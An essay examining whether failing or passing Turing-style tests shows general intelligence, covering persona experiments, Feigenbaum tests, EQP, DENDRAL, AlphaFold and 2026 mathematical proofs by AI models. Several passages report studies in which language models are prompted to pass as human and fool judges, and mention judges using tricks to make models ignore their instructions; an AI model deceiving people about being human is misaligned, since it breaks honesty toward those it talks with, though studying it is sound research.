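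The one-in-three rule adds to the problem. If each judge independently has an 80% chance of detecting the machine, all three detect it with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, so the machine passes about 49% of the time even with good judges. Feigenbaum allowed for up to ten fields. With nine fields, and a rule that at least three of the nine judges must fail to detect the machine, it would pass only about 26% of the time.

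These weaknesses all make passing easier, so a machine that fails a Feigenbaum test was probably fairly easy to tell from a human expert. But the judges may have recognised it by something unrelated to generality.

The choice of pass mark matters just as much in real trials. *Who are you?* describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players each had two-minute chats with either a person or a language model. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall and in 60% of the games against a bot. A bot that judges spot 60% of the time would usually pass a 20-round test, as we have just seen, and that rate is also below the 70% in Turing's prediction. But the bot would fail a test that required judges to do no better than chance, because a 60% rate across so many players could not be due to luck.

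### Failing without being narrow

A false failure occurs when a system fails a test of generality for a reason other than a lack of general intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that intelligent creatures might not share our way of life, might refuse to play games of pretence, or might speak languages with very different conventions about what to say and when.

Humans can do poorly on such a test without lacking general intelligence. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) describe earlier research in Finland that used a game of the same format, in which members of one social group try to pass as members of another. Even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finnish society, found it hard to imitate majority Finns.

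Armstrong makes the point with a different group in *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence*. Autism can impair social skills, Armstrong writes, but mildly autistic people are still general intelligences who can perform well across many domains. Their general intelligence is not enough to remove the impairment. If that is true of people, a machine that had learned topology, tax law and organic chemistry from scratch could also have a weakness in conversation that its other abilities cannot make up for.

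Systems that can prove hard theorems have a further handicap in a Turing test, because a judge who sees one answer a research-level question in seconds will know that it isn't an ordinary person. Feigenbaum's ultraintelligent computer is an extreme case, but an ordinary language model also knows far more facts than any human witness and has to hide most of them to pass. Systems that solve formal problems are therefore especially likely to fail because they exceed human abilities, not because they lack general intelligence.

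A machine's style can also reveal it, for example if its paragraphs are too neat or it never makes a typing mistake. Or it may not have been trained in impersonation, which takes practice, just as most mathematicians would need practice to pass as professional footballers.

### The same model with and without a persona

The best evidence on false failures comes from experiments that changed only a model's instructions. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for finding research participants. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. They analysed 1,023 games.

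Jones and Bergen gave some models only brief instructions to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that they were human, with background such as recent news. They also told other models to act as a young, introverted person who was familiar with internet culture and inclined to use slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules to turn a user's words into a reply. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge chose it as the human, so we would expect 50% if judges were guessing.

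| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |

When a few sentences in the prompt told GPT-4.5 to act shy and use slang, judges picked it as the human far more often than they picked the actual human. Without those sentences, they usually identified it as the machine. The prompt cannot have changed whether GPT-4.5 is able to learn new domains, so one of the two results must be misleading about whether it is general.

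This is very damaging to the third premise. Suppose a model like GPT-4.5 had also proved an important theorem. Someone who ran the paired test with the brief instructions would conclude that the strong hypothesis was false. A colleague could then tell the same model to act like an introverted 19-year-old, and it would pass the Turing test, so the refutation would no longer hold.

At the bottom of the table, GPT-4o and ELIZA had about the same win rate, although GPT-4o can translate, write code and answer questions about history, and ELIZA can do none of these. GPT-4.5 without a persona also did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. If failing the test were a good sign of narrowness, the win rates of these models and ELIZA should have been far apart.

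Jones and Bergen argue that needing a persona does not undermine a pass. Every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and a language model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. They also note that developers could train the behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. This is a reasonable defence of the passes, but it makes the failures weaker evidence, because it implies that a capable model can fail merely because nobody told it how to behave.

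The results also depended on the judges. LLaMa without the persona won 47% of its games on Prolific, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, but only 26% against the students. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have benefited from common ground, since they could check whether a witness knew the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. A general intelligence unfamiliar with the campus might also fail the lunch question.

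Few judges tried to measure intelligence in Turing's sense. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the most reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it did not know something an AI would know. Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as random keystrokes, or used known tricks for making language models ignore their instructions. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test might be best regarded as a test of "humanlikeness" rather than a direct test of intelligence.

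Jones and Bergen ran a further trial of 396 games with 15-minute conversations, in case five minutes was too short to expose a good imitator. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. It won 59% of its games, while LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges could spot a bad imitation, whereas if they had paid no attention, all the machines would have won about half their games.

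### Other languages and other judges

Jones and Bergen ran their trials in English with American participants and personas written by researchers. Segersven and Henttonen changed all three in May 2026. They expected GPT-5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. They gave the model the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own prompt, instead of writing a persona for it. Their only addition was an instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

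Each judge put written questions to the model and to another participant, with no time limit. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided, so the model passed. But with so few judges, the result would also fit judges who are right about two-thirds of the time. The trial is better evidence about how people judge. The judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and when they relied on language they were wrong more often than right.

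The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that the Turing test could guarantee only "culturally-oriented intelligence", and predicted that no machine would ever pass it. Machines have now passed it in two languages, which weakens his prediction. But his point about culture still counts against the third premise, since a mind could be general without belonging to the judge's culture.

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) had AI systems try to tell human from machine in 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute trials. The original human judges had been right about 69% of the time when the model had no persona and 40% when it had one. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy also fell when the model had a persona, from 96% to 59%. GPTZero, a commercial detector that uses statistical patterns in the wording, was right 89% of the time overall, and personas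 did not reduce its accuracy.

Models that had fooled most people would fail if GPTZero were the judge. It is hard to see why a general intelligence would have to use each word as often as humans do, so this kind of failure is not evidence about generality. GPTZero also identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero is more a detector of language models than of AI.

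In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups, each acting as both judge and respondent. The people still sometimes mistook the models for humans.

None of these judges was an elite scientist questioning a supposed colleague. The closest test here to a Feigenbaum test is a trial with rock climbers that Segersven and Ilkka Arminen ran in 2025. The language model knew climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A person who had read every book on climbing but never climbed might fail in the same way. The climbers detected a lack of climbing experience, which is a real difference between the model and a climber, but most humans lack that experience too.

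### How false failures weaken the evidence

Even an imperfect test can supply evidence if non-general systems fail it much more often than general ones. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability that a non-general system fails by the probability that a general system fails. When a system fails the test, we multiply the prior odds that it is not general by this ratio.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of non-general systems fail the test. If only 10% of general systems fail it, the ratio is 95/10, or 9.5, and a failure is fairly strong evidence that a system is not general. If 60% of general systems fail, the ratio is 95/60, or about 1.6. The last two columns show how likely it is that a system which failed is not general, depending on how likely we thought that was before the test.

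| General systems that fail | Likelihood ratio | If the chance was 50% before | If the chance was 20% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 90% | 70% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 61% | 28% |
| 95% | 1 | 50% | 20% |

In the last row, general systems fail as often as non-general ones, so the test cannot distinguish them. This could plausibly happen if developers have trained their models to say that they are AI and the tester gives no instructions, because nearly every model would then fail, whatever else it can do.

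Under the third premise, no general system fails the test, so a failure would be conclusive. Nobody has measured how often general systems actually fail, and doing so would require first knowing which systems are general. But the persona experiments show that the failure rate depends heavily on how the tester sets up the test, and it is likely to be higher among systems that can prove hard theorems, for the reason Feigenbaum gave.

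More rounds do not solve this. If a machine fails twice for unrelated reasons, the ratios multiply, so two failures at 9.5 each give a combined ratio of about 90. But a machine that writes too formally in the first conversation will probably do the same in later ones. Extra rounds then make us more certain that judges can recognise the machine, without making us more certain why.

A tester learns more from the judges' explanations than from the score, because a system can fail without lacking an ability. "It could not follow a simple story about a family" suggests a missing ability, but "It knew too much" does not. Some theorem provers solve formal problems but would fail the test without any need for a judge, because they accept only formal statements and cannot answer a greeting. Even then, the failure does not show whether they lack the ability to converse or only the means, since a mathematician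 who could communicate only in formal logic would also fail.

### Passing without being general

The opposite error is to count a specialised system as general because it passes such a test. IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence*, Armstrong says that AI scientists of earlier decades would have thought the quiz needed a general intelligence, but big data and clever algorithms were enough. Armstrong came to suspect that a narrow AI, finely tuned for the purpose, could also pass the Turing test.

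In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a person with paranoid schizophrenia. Psychiatrists could tell its conversations from those of real patients only about as well as by guessing. The judges were experts, but they could attribute odd replies to the patient's condition. A later chatbot, Eugene Goostman, imitated a 13-year-old from Odesa who spoke English as a second language, and a third of the judges in one competition thought it was human.

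A false failure can make the strong hypothesis look refuted when it isn't, and a pass by a system tuned to the test can hide a real refutation. Suppose a company joins a specialised theorem prover to a chatbot built to imitate people. The combined system proves theorems and passes the Turing test, so a tester would call it general and the hypothesis would survive. But if neither part can learn anything new, the system is a counterexample to the hypothesis, and the tester would miss it because the system passed.

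Jones and Bergen doubt that a machine can pass the three-party game through tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than at least half of the people it competes with. That is a much harder standard than the ones PARRY and Goostman met. But the game still measures how human a machine seems over a few minutes of conversation, and a machine could pass without being able to learn a new trade.

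### "No domains of stupidity"

Armstrong proposed a different test in a further essay, *General intelligence test*. There, Armstrong defined a general intelligence as one that does not perform stupidly in a new environment, rather than one that performs well in most environments. On this view, the Turing test was always an attempt to catch a machine being stupid. The judge could raise any topic, and there are too many possible conversations for a machine to prepare for them all. But people now produce millions of conversations every hour, and a machine with enough of this data and some clever algorithms might cope. Armstrong concluded that testers should choose something outside the machine's area of competence, without revealing it in advance.

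Commenters pointed out that humans do stupid things in many new environments; most people, for example, would struggle to find a typo in a web page's code. One commenter also argued that a judge can already ask about real-world problems in a Turing test, so no new test is needed. Armstrong answered that describing an action is often much easier than performing it, and that a language system that could work a joystick well enough to catch a ball would provide "huge evidence of general intelligence".

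Another commenter replied that engineers could easily add a ball-catching program to a conversational one. Armstrong said this was why a machine's origin matters so much: only a machine that developed the skill without such additions would be certain to be general. The commenter thought this too strict, because human brains also have dedicated machinery for vision and movement that our general intelligence could not replace.

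Armstrong conceded that the criteria were unfair to the AI, as the Turing test arguably is, and could not think of a method with both good sensitivity and specificity. In a test for generality, high sensitivity means that general systems rarely fail, and high specificity means that non-general systems rarely pass. The paired test needs high sensitivity most, because its conclusion is based on a failure. Armstrong's test is strong on specificity instead. A chatbot tuned for conversation would fail it, but so would many people.

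Another commenter suggested judging machines on how insightful they are instead of how human they seem, and noted that this would make the test easier for autistic people to pass. Judging insight removes the need for impersonation, which is the most obvious source of false failures.

### Replacing impersonation with work

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) complains that entrants in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, needed to simulate human typing errors to fool the judges. He proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which assesses work instead. The subject, a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs a series of work tasks lasting several days. For example, the subject might train as a call centre operator and then take calls,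 with continuing feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

The subject doesn't know beforehand what the judge has planned. Ng contrasts this with most AI benchmarks, whose makers set the questions in advance, so developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly. The test also includes a training period, which brings it closer to measuring general intelligence as a capacity to learn. A machine isn't penalized for being faster than a person, knowing more or writing in an odd style, unless these things make it worse at the job.

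If a system proved an important theorem but could not learn to work in a call centre, even after training and feedback, that would be better evidence of narrowness than a failed Turing test. It would still not be conclusive, because many people with general intelligence would not match a skilled professional after a few days, and a deaf mathematician might be unable to take the calls at all.

A pass would be hard to interpret for a different reason. McPherson (2021) argues in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* that success at any single task cannot show general intelligence, which requires adapting to situations nobody foresaw. Such tests also assume that the task needs general intelligence, and McPherson warns that people may later change their minds about that. For example, a company might well build a specialised conversational system for call centres.

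A judge can reduce both problems by setting several unrelated jobs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a general system has a 30% chance of failing any one job and a non-general system has a 95% chance. One failure gives a likelihood ratio of only about 3. If the results are independent, five failures out of five give a ratio of more than 300. They will not be independent if all five jobs involve telephone calls and the system cannot process speech fast enough for conversation, so the judge should choose jobs that a system would fail for different reasons.

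## Have specialised systems already done work said to need general intelligence?

A system as narrow as a pocket calculator clearly lacks general intelligence, so the only open question is whether it can do a task said to require it. Several narrow systems have done tasks that well-informed people thought would require general intelligence. These cases count most when someone said beforehand that the task required it, because critics of the hypothesis then can't have picked an easy task afterwards.

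### Chess

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the clearest such prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a popular book about minds, logic and self-reference. He predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. Any that could would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and one might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry.

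Hofstadter argued that real intelligence depends on an ability to "jump out of the system" and look at it from above, and that a program with this ability could not be confined to chess. This is the strong hypothesis, with chess counted among the tasks that need general intelligence, and the reasoning is close to Ruthenis's argument for a single mechanism. Hofstadter presented it as a personal opinion that might change.

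IBM's Deep Blue won its first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 but lost the match. It won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. Between the two matches, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the program could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one. It won't, because bishops move diagonally. Deep Blue followed this rule when it played but could not state it, because the program could only produce an excellent next move.

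Davis nevertheless thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, working out the program's weaknesses and exploiting them. Davis added that even if a later program overcame this, a reasoner who can abstract would still have far greater creative powers than one who can't. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what general minds can do elsewhere and doesn't show that chess requires general intelligence.

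An ordinary phone can now run a chess program that beats the world champion without human help but still can't discuss poetry. The claim therefore can't be defended by arguing that Deep Blue's win was partly human because IBM's engineers adjusted it between games. Hofstadter gave up the claim even before Deep Blue won a match, telling the *New York Times* in 1996 that a player can bypass deep thinking in chess, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

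Armstrong also argued in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* that anyone who had thought general intelligence feasible in 1956 should have become less confident. Narrow programs had beaten people at chess and *Jeopardy!*, and cars could drive themselves but do little else, while general systems had made hardly any progress. This inference was reasonable in 2014, but general-purpose models have since undermined much of it. It also concerned whether engineers can build general systems at all, whereas the chess result shows that they didn't need one to win at chess, which later progress on general systems cannot change.

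### Theorems

Mathematical proof has long been a more plausible test of pure reasoning than chess. In early spring 1959, an IBM 704 running a program of about 20,000 instructions proved its first theorem in school geometry. Herbert Gelernter and two colleagues at IBM described the results in *Empirical explorations of the geometry theorem machine* (1960). The program worked backwards from the statement it had to prove, looking for simpler statements that would imply it. Its users also entered a diagram as a list of coordinates, and the program discarded any intermediate statement that was false in the diagram.

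Feigenbaum later wrote that the program did better on a standardised geometry test than any of the thousands of high-school students who took it. Gelernter and colleagues reported only that it had solved many problems from textbooks and final examinations. Even this more modest result rules out any claim that school geometry needs general intelligence. But teachers already had the answers to these problems, and a defender of the strong hypothesis would care more about a theorem that nobody had been able to prove.

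EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, proved one in 1996. The problem concerned Boolean algebra, which describes how "or" and "not" behave. In 1933 the mathematician Edward Huntington showed that all its laws follow from three equations. Two of them say that the order and grouping of terms do not matter. Writing + for "or" and n for "not", the third is:

> n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

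Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a slightly simpler equation would do instead:

> n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Robbins's equation is true in ordinary logic. Let x be "it is raining" and y be "it is cold". Then n(x + y) means that it is neither raining nor cold, and n(x + n(y)) means that it is cold but not raining. One of these is true whenever it isn't raining, so denying both means that it is raining, which is x. It is harder to determine whether every system that obeys Robbins's equation, along with the rules about order and grouping, must also obey all the other laws of Boolean algebra. Robbins and Huntington could not find a proof. Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the twentieth century, also worked on the problem with his students.

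*Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) makes clear that people made an essential contribution to the solution. Around 1980 Larry Wos, a colleague of McCune's at Argonne, suggested that a student, S. Winker, look for extra conditions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. Winker found several. He proved by hand, with some insight from computer searches, that containing two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C) is enough.

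Every Boolean algebra contains such a pair, because D can be "false", and "C or false" is just C. Winker had therefore shown that the original conjecture is true if and only if every system that obeys Robbins's equation contains such a pair, but nobody could determine whether every such system does.

McCune gave the problem to EQP on 2 October 1996, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *breakthrough in AI*, a post to a mailing list. EQP assumed that there was no such pair and derived consequences until it reached a contradiction on 10 October, after about eight days on a single processor, using 30 megabytes of memory. McCune then used EQP's proof to guide a second program, Otter, which wrote out every step in a form that a very simple checking program could confirm. He checked Winker's part in the same way.

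McCune also had to keep the search from growing too large. When order and grouping don't matter, a program can match two expressions in many ways. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives the example of one expression with three terms and another with four, which have 1,044,569 possible matches. A shortcut in EQP cut these to 139. The shortcut meant EQP could in theory miss a proof that existed, although this never seemed to happen in practice.

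EQP was a very narrow program. It worked only with equations, took a short file of formulas and settings as input, and couldn't hold a conversation. It is a counterexample if the tasks said to need general intelligence include "prove a theorem that has defeated good mathematicians, once someone has stated it formally". It is a weaker one if the task is "settle the Robbins problem, starting from Robbins's own question", because Winker supplied the intermediate goal.

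A defender could also say that the theorem wasn't important. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* says that the staff knew of no practical applications and only a few theoretical ones. But it also corrects the newspaper's claim that computers had previously proved only easy conjectures, so EQP was not the first program to prove a hard one. Later provers, such as DeepMind's AlphaProof, have tackled much harder problems.

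These results are a problem for Ruthenis's 2023 claim that an AI research assistant without general intelligence would contribute no novel results, since EQP had contributed one in 1996. Ruthenis could reply that EQP is a tool and not an assistant, because a logician has to give it a suitable equation. That distinction is fair, but it requires more of a system than contributing novel results.

### Expert science

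Many philosophers doubted that any procedure could make scientific discoveries. Popper, for one, held that logic can test a hypothesis but that there is no logical method of having new ideas. The DENDRAL project, which began at Stanford in 1965, was partly an attempt to find out whether a program could form hypotheses in chemistry.

DENDRAL's task was to work out the structure of a molecule from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and sorts the fragments by mass. A chemist doing this has to guess which molecule would break up in that way, which is difficult because there can be so many candidates. There are 75 ways to connect 10 carbon atoms and 22 hydrogen atoms, but 366,319 ways to connect 20 carbons and 42 hydrogens. DENDRAL could list every arrangement that the rules of chemical bonding allow, without repeating any. It ruled most of them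 out using chemists' knowledge, such as the fact that single bonds usually break more easily than double bonds.

*DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), a history of the project, explains how that knowledge got into the program. The developers showed an early version to Carl Djerassi, an international authority on mass spectrometry, who "saw how stupid the program was". He then assigned experts from his laboratory to work with the programmers almost daily. At the time, most AI researchers thought that intelligence came mainly from powerful reasoning, and many were looking for general problem-solving methods. The DENDRAL team instead deliberately chose a narrow problem with a clear measure of success and gave the program as much specific knowledge as they could. Chemists who had not helped build the program later used it in their own research.

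This was a success for specialisation, but Lindsay and colleagues, who were describing their own project, add that it did not show which approach was better. DENDRAL identified molecules by applying rules that people already knew, so a philosopher could still say that it had discovered no new theory.

A second program, Meta-DENDRAL, came closer. It looked for the rules themselves by finding regularities in how related molecules broke apart. According to Feigenbaum, one of its developers, it found a new model of how one family of organic molecules fragments. A mainstream chemistry journal published the result in 1976 because it added to the theory of the subject. Meta-DENDRAL could do nothing outside mass spectrometry, so it refutes any version of the hypothesis that lists "find a new and publishable scientific rule" among the tasks that need general intelligence. But the team designed it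 as an interactive tool for professional chemists to control, and it's hard to tell from the published result how much of the judgement came from the chemists.

Feigenbaum wrote that by 2003 people had built tens of thousands of expert systems in medicine, engineering and business, and that one had helped plan NATO air operations during the war in Bosnia. He called the performance of some of them "world-class" but said that none would pass the Turing test. He was not a neutral judge, because he had spent his career on these systems.

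### Proteins and genomes

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape of a single protein in a laboratory can take months or years. For half a century, biologists had hoped to calculate it from the sequence of amino acids alone. They regarded this as a grand challenge for biology and seldom as a test of general intelligence, so DeepMind's AlphaFold did not refute a famous prediction like Hofstadter's. But human judgement seemed to help. In 2010, the best players of Foldit, an online puzzle game, could still improve some protein models more than the leading software could.

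AlphaFold made its breakthrough in 2020 at CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2021 that its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms.

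In 2022 DeepMind released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those then catalogued. Researchers have used them to study antibiotic resistance and to help model the human nuclear pore, a ring of about a thousand protein molecules that controls what enters and leaves the cell nucleus. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins.

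AlphaFold refutes the hypothesis if the tasks said to need general intelligence include predicting protein structures about as accurately as a laboratory can measure them. It doesn't refute the claim that Nobel Prize-winning research needs general intelligence, because the prize went to the people who built AlphaFold. The system can't explain why a protein folds as it does or decide which protein would be interesting to study, and it is unreliable at predicting how a single mutation will change a protein's shape.

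DeepMind followed it in June 2025 with AlphaGenome, which takes a stretch of DNA up to a million letters long and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active each gene will be in a particular kind of cell. In the developers' comparison, it matched or beat the best rival models on 24 of 26 tests of predicting what a mutation does. In one demonstration, it correctly predicted that mutations from leukaemia patients would switch on a nearby gene that contributes to the disease, though biologists already knew about this mechanism and had chosen the mutations.

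AlphaGenome also often outperformed genetics models that predict only one kind of measurement. This is some evidence that breadth is efficient, but AlphaGenome can still only make predictions about DNA.

### Did people supply the generality?

The main objection to all these cases is that people did the part that needed general intelligence. They chose the problem, found a way to represent it and collected the data before the machine took over. Lindsay and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe DENDRAL as lending "needed assistance to human intelligence".

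| System | What people supplied beforehand | What people did while it worked | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Chess knowledge and a library of openings | Adjusted it between games | Chose the moves |
| EQP | Winker's condition and a search strategy | Nothing during the successful run | Proved that every such system meets the condition |
| Meta-DENDRAL | A notation for molecules and a set of spectra | Directed its work | Found rules of fragmentation |
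| AlphaFold | The network's design and about 170,000 known structures | Nothing | Predicted new structures |

The reply is that a system's makers aren't part of it, just as AlphaGo's designers aren't part of AlphaGo. A human mathematician who proves a theorem also depends on teachers, textbooks and notation that other people invented, but we don't say the teachers proved it.

This reply works very well for AlphaFold. DeepMind's researchers framed the problem once, and the program then predicted structures for 200 million proteins, nearly all of which the researchers had never looked at. Designing a program to predict protein structures is a separate task from predicting them. The design was certainly hard research and took people with general intelligence, but AlphaFold made the predictions by itself. The same distinction applies to a chess program on a phone.

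The reply only partly succeeds for EQP, because Winker's condition was specific to a single problem. To settle another open question with EQP, someone might have to find another such condition. If people have to do this every time, they are doing part of the task as well as building the machine.

The reply fails when framing the problem is most of the work. Under Kepler's third law, for example, the cube of a planet's average distance from the sun is proportional to the square of the time it takes to orbit. Suppose you give a program a table of these distances and times, with the Earth's set to 1. Jupiter's distance is 5.20 and its time is 11.86 years, and 5.20³ and 11.86² are both about 141. A program that tries only the first three powers of each number has nine combinations to check, and will find the law immediately. In the 1970s, a program called BACON rediscovered the law from data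 much like this. Kepler took years, partly because he had to work out the distances from observations made on a moving Earth, and didn't know which quantities were related.

BACON arrived at the same equation as Kepler, but it did only a small part of the work of discovering the laws of planetary motion. It found the pattern in a table of data it was given, which a specialised program can do.

This gives a rough way to judge other cases, which is to hold fixed everything people have supplied and test the system on new instances of the task without help. If it keeps succeeding, as AlphaFold did, it can do the task itself. If it stops until someone reformulates the next problem, people are still part of the system. Meta-DENDRAL would have to pass this test on new families of molecules, without a chemist directing it, before it could count as a clear refuting case.

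### What is left on the list

Hofstadter's version of the hypothesis is false, and so is any version that says general intelligence is needed to win a game with fixed rules, prove an open theorem from a suitable formal statement, or make expert predictions about well-defined objects such as proteins. These tasks are difficult and some are important, but each has a clear goal and a set of possible answers that people can describe in advance. For example, DENDRAL's designers could define every molecule it might propose before seeing any spectra.

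A narrower version survives, in which the list contains only open-ended work:

> If a system, within a stated budget, repeatedly finds problems that experts in a field consider worth solving, and forms the new concepts it needs to solve them, without people supplying the problems or the concepts, it has general intelligence.

This is close to Ruthenis's claim about inventing new fields of mathematics. None of the systems in the table refutes that claim, because people chose all of the systems' problems and most of their concepts. But the lack of a counterexample supports the claim only weakly, because hardly any of the designers were trying to build a system that chooses its own problems.

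In the 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that started with about a hundred basic concepts, mostly from set theory, and a few hundred rules of thumb for combining them and judging which results were interesting. Nobody gave it a theorem to prove. It came up with the natural numbers and the primes, and then Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Davis calls Lenat's thesis "startlingly original", but also lists "the cheats of AM" among the methodological sins of the period.

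Mathematicians already knew everything important that AM found, and after its early successes it produced little of interest. Lenat later concluded that it had done so well partly because he had written its concepts as short Lisp programs, and small random changes to such programs often produce meaningful mathematics. Some of AM's success therefore came from his choice of representation. A program like AM that kept finding important new concepts in mathematics for years, but could not learn anything else, would refute the narrower version too.

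## What do the mathematical results of general-purpose models show?

In 2026, AI models proved several of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science. EQP and AlphaFold were obviously narrow, so people could argue only about whether their tasks belonged on the list. With the new results, nobody doubts that the tasks are hard and important, but people disagree about whether the models are general.

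### From AlphaProof to general-purpose models

In 2024 the best mathematical results still came from specialised systems. That July, Google DeepMind tested two programs on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest that gives top school students nine hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. But people had to translate the problems into Lean before AlphaProof could start, and it took up to three days to solve a single problem.

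A year later an OpenAI model scored 35 on a new set of problems, enough for gold. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, it was a general-purpose reasoning model. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, contrasted it with earlier programs for games such as Go and poker, which researchers typically spent years developing and which could do little else. Brown's colleague Alexander Wei, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, attributed the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers during training, and to more computing time for each problem.

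DeepMind also switched to a general language model, and reached the same score in 2025 with a version of Gemini. However, it had given that version extra training on mathematical proofs and access to a collection of worked solutions. A general-purpose model can therefore still get its mathematical skill from a great deal of training in mathematics.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number cannot grow much faster than n. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and said it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks.

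In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least ten years. The results came from an early version of Astra, the company's next major model. Two months later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once.

### An unfamiliar proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

The October manuscripts included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems like scheduling a conference with many time slots, where each rule fixes one speaker's slot exactly from another's, such as "Ben speaks two slots after Ana". If some timetable obeys every rule, you can find it easily by trying each slot for Ana in turn, because the rules then determine the slot of everyone linked to her.

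Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes extremely hard once no timetable is perfect. If he is right, then with enough slots, no fast method can distinguish a list where some timetable obeys 99% of the rules from one where no timetable obeys more than 1%. (This assumes, as nearly all experts do, that P ≠ NP.) The conjecture also implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast method can improve even slightly on one of the main ways of finding approximate answers.

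*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes text messages about the proof from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for many years and is married to Aaronson. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". In this field, a code is a way of rewriting a message with so much redundancy that a checker can test it by reading only a few symbols. The new code was different from the "long code" and "short code" that researchers already had. Moshkovitz also found the paper too badly written for anyone to read without help from an AI, and suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

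### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2×2 grid with top row a, b and bottom row c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20×20 grid, each formula has 20! terms, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

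*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes what the models proved. In Anthropic's version, the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n×n grid grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to (log n)^(1/3). That power rises very slowly but eventually passes any fixed number, so no method can work in n² or even n¹⁰⁰ steps. The best known methods take about 2ⁿ steps, far more than this proven minimum.

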